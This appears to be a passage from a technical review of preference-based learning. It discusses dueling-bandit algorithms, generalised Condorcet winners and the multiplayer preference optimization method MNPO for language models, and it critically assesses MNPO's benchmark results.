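DKWT returns an option even if no generalised Condorcet winner exists. Suppose that $k=2$ and that a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. If a and b duel first, a advances and loses to c, so the algorithm returns c. It returns a if b and c duel first, and b if c and a duel first. Haddenhorst and colleagues, in their work on testing for ordinary Condorcet winners, warn that algorithms can produce such false winners without anyone noticing. A comparable test for generalised winners remains an open problem. *Finding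 Optimal Arms in Non-stochastic Combinatorial Bandits with Semi-bandit Feedback* (2022), which has the same goal as DKWT but a fixed number of queries, describes the existence of a generalised Condorcet winner as a common assumption.

### From options to policies

WBA and DKWT rely on showing the same option many times, but rerunning a policy usually produces a different trajectory. Of the algorithms above, only PbOP+ allows for this variation, but its evaluator compares trajectories in pairs.

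One could try to extend PbOP+ by replacing the preference function with a function that gives the probability of choosing each trajectory from a set of $k$. One could still fit it by least squares, but the regret bound would depend on the Eluder dimension of the new function class, which could be much larger. If the goal were a generalised Condorcet winner, the candidate test would also have to compare each policy with groups of rivals. With only 100 policies and sets of five, each policy has 3,764,376 possible groups of four rivals.

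Randomness can also make duels and set choices favor different policies, even if the evaluator has a perfect ranking of trajectories. Suppose a steady policy always produces a trajectory of quality 5. Several risky policies each produce one of quality 9 with probability 45% and one of quality 1 otherwise, independently of each other. The steady policy wins 55% of its duels against each risky policy. In a set with two risky policies, it wins only if both produce trajectories of quality 1, which happens 30% of the time, while each risky policy wins 35% of the time. With four risky policies, the steady policy wins 9% of the time and each risky policy wins 23%.

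A learner that looks for the policy whose trajectories are chosen most often from large sets will therefore favour policies that occasionally do very well over policies that are reliably good. That may suit an image generator whose users keep one picture out of five, but it is a poor goal for a delivery robot, which makes each trip once.

### Games with several players

For language models, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, extend the two-player preference game to $k$ players. Their method, MNPO, has an objective that looks like a choice from a set, since each player tries to maximise the probability that its answer beats the answers of all the others together. A penalty keeps each player close to a reference model. But the update uses only duels:

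$$\pi_i^{t+1}(y)\propto\Big(\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j^t(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{k-1}}\exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}P(y\succ\pi_j^t)\Big).$$

The average win rate in the exponent equals the win rate against an opponent drawn at random from the other $k-1$ players. If all players start from the same model and share an evaluator, they stay identical, and the update becomes Hedge playing against itself, as in SPO. The paper claims that the average policy converges when the players share an evaluator. In that case, the update has the same goal as the two-player game.

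A game based on real set choices could have a different solution. Suppose three players each offer route A, B or C, and evaluators choose at random between identical offers. If two players offer C, the remaining player wins about 33% of the time by also offering C but 35% of the time by offering A. It is therefore not an equilibrium for all three players to offer C, although C wins all its duels.

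In the main practical version, TD-MNPO, the opponents are earlier versions of the model. Each training example is a pair of answers, with $y_w$ preferred to $y_l$. With a squared loss, training minimises

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\sum_j\lambda_j\log\frac{\pi_j(y_w)}{\pi_j(y_l)}-c\Big)^2,$$

where the weights $\lambda_j$ set the influence of each earlier version and $c$ is a target. The new model thus has to favour the preferred answer more strongly than a weighted combination of its predecessors did. A "player" here is any model that appears in this formula. By this definition, DPO is a two-player game against the reference model. The paper's comparison table counts INPO, an earlier method, as a three-player game because it uses both the current model and the reference model, although the abstract describes INPO as restricted to two players.

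In another version, HT-MNPO, each player learns from its own reward model, so the players represent evaluators with different standards. Wu, Huang and colleagues give no convergence guarantee for this version. It also uses pairwise feedback.

### Results with several players

In the experiments, Gemma-2-9B-it, a small open model, was trained for three rounds. GPT-5-mini judged the answers on three benchmarks. Results are win rates in percent for AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, and scores out of 10 for MT-Bench.

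| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| TD-MNPO | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |
| HT-MNPO, ArmoRM | 57.63 | 50.93 | 7.52 |
| HT-MNPO, Skywork | 56.01 | 50.34 | 7.40 |
| HT-MNPO, Athene | 59.64 | 51.17 | 7.07 |

TD-MNPO did better than the three earlier methods on every benchmark, with its largest lead on Arena-Hard. The tables give no error estimates, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. The paper also cites results on AIME-24, a mathematics test, as evidence of stronger reasoning. TD-MNPO answered one of the 30 problems correctly (3.33%), and the earlier methods answered none.

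These results don't show that extra players help with cyclic preferences. The labels for TD-MNPO came from ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each answer a score, so the labels could not form a cycle. TD-MNPO's gains may instead come from steadier training, since averaging over several earlier versions dampens sudden changes. A majority vote among HT-MNPO's three reward models could produce a cycle if they ranked answers differently, but each player learned from only one model.
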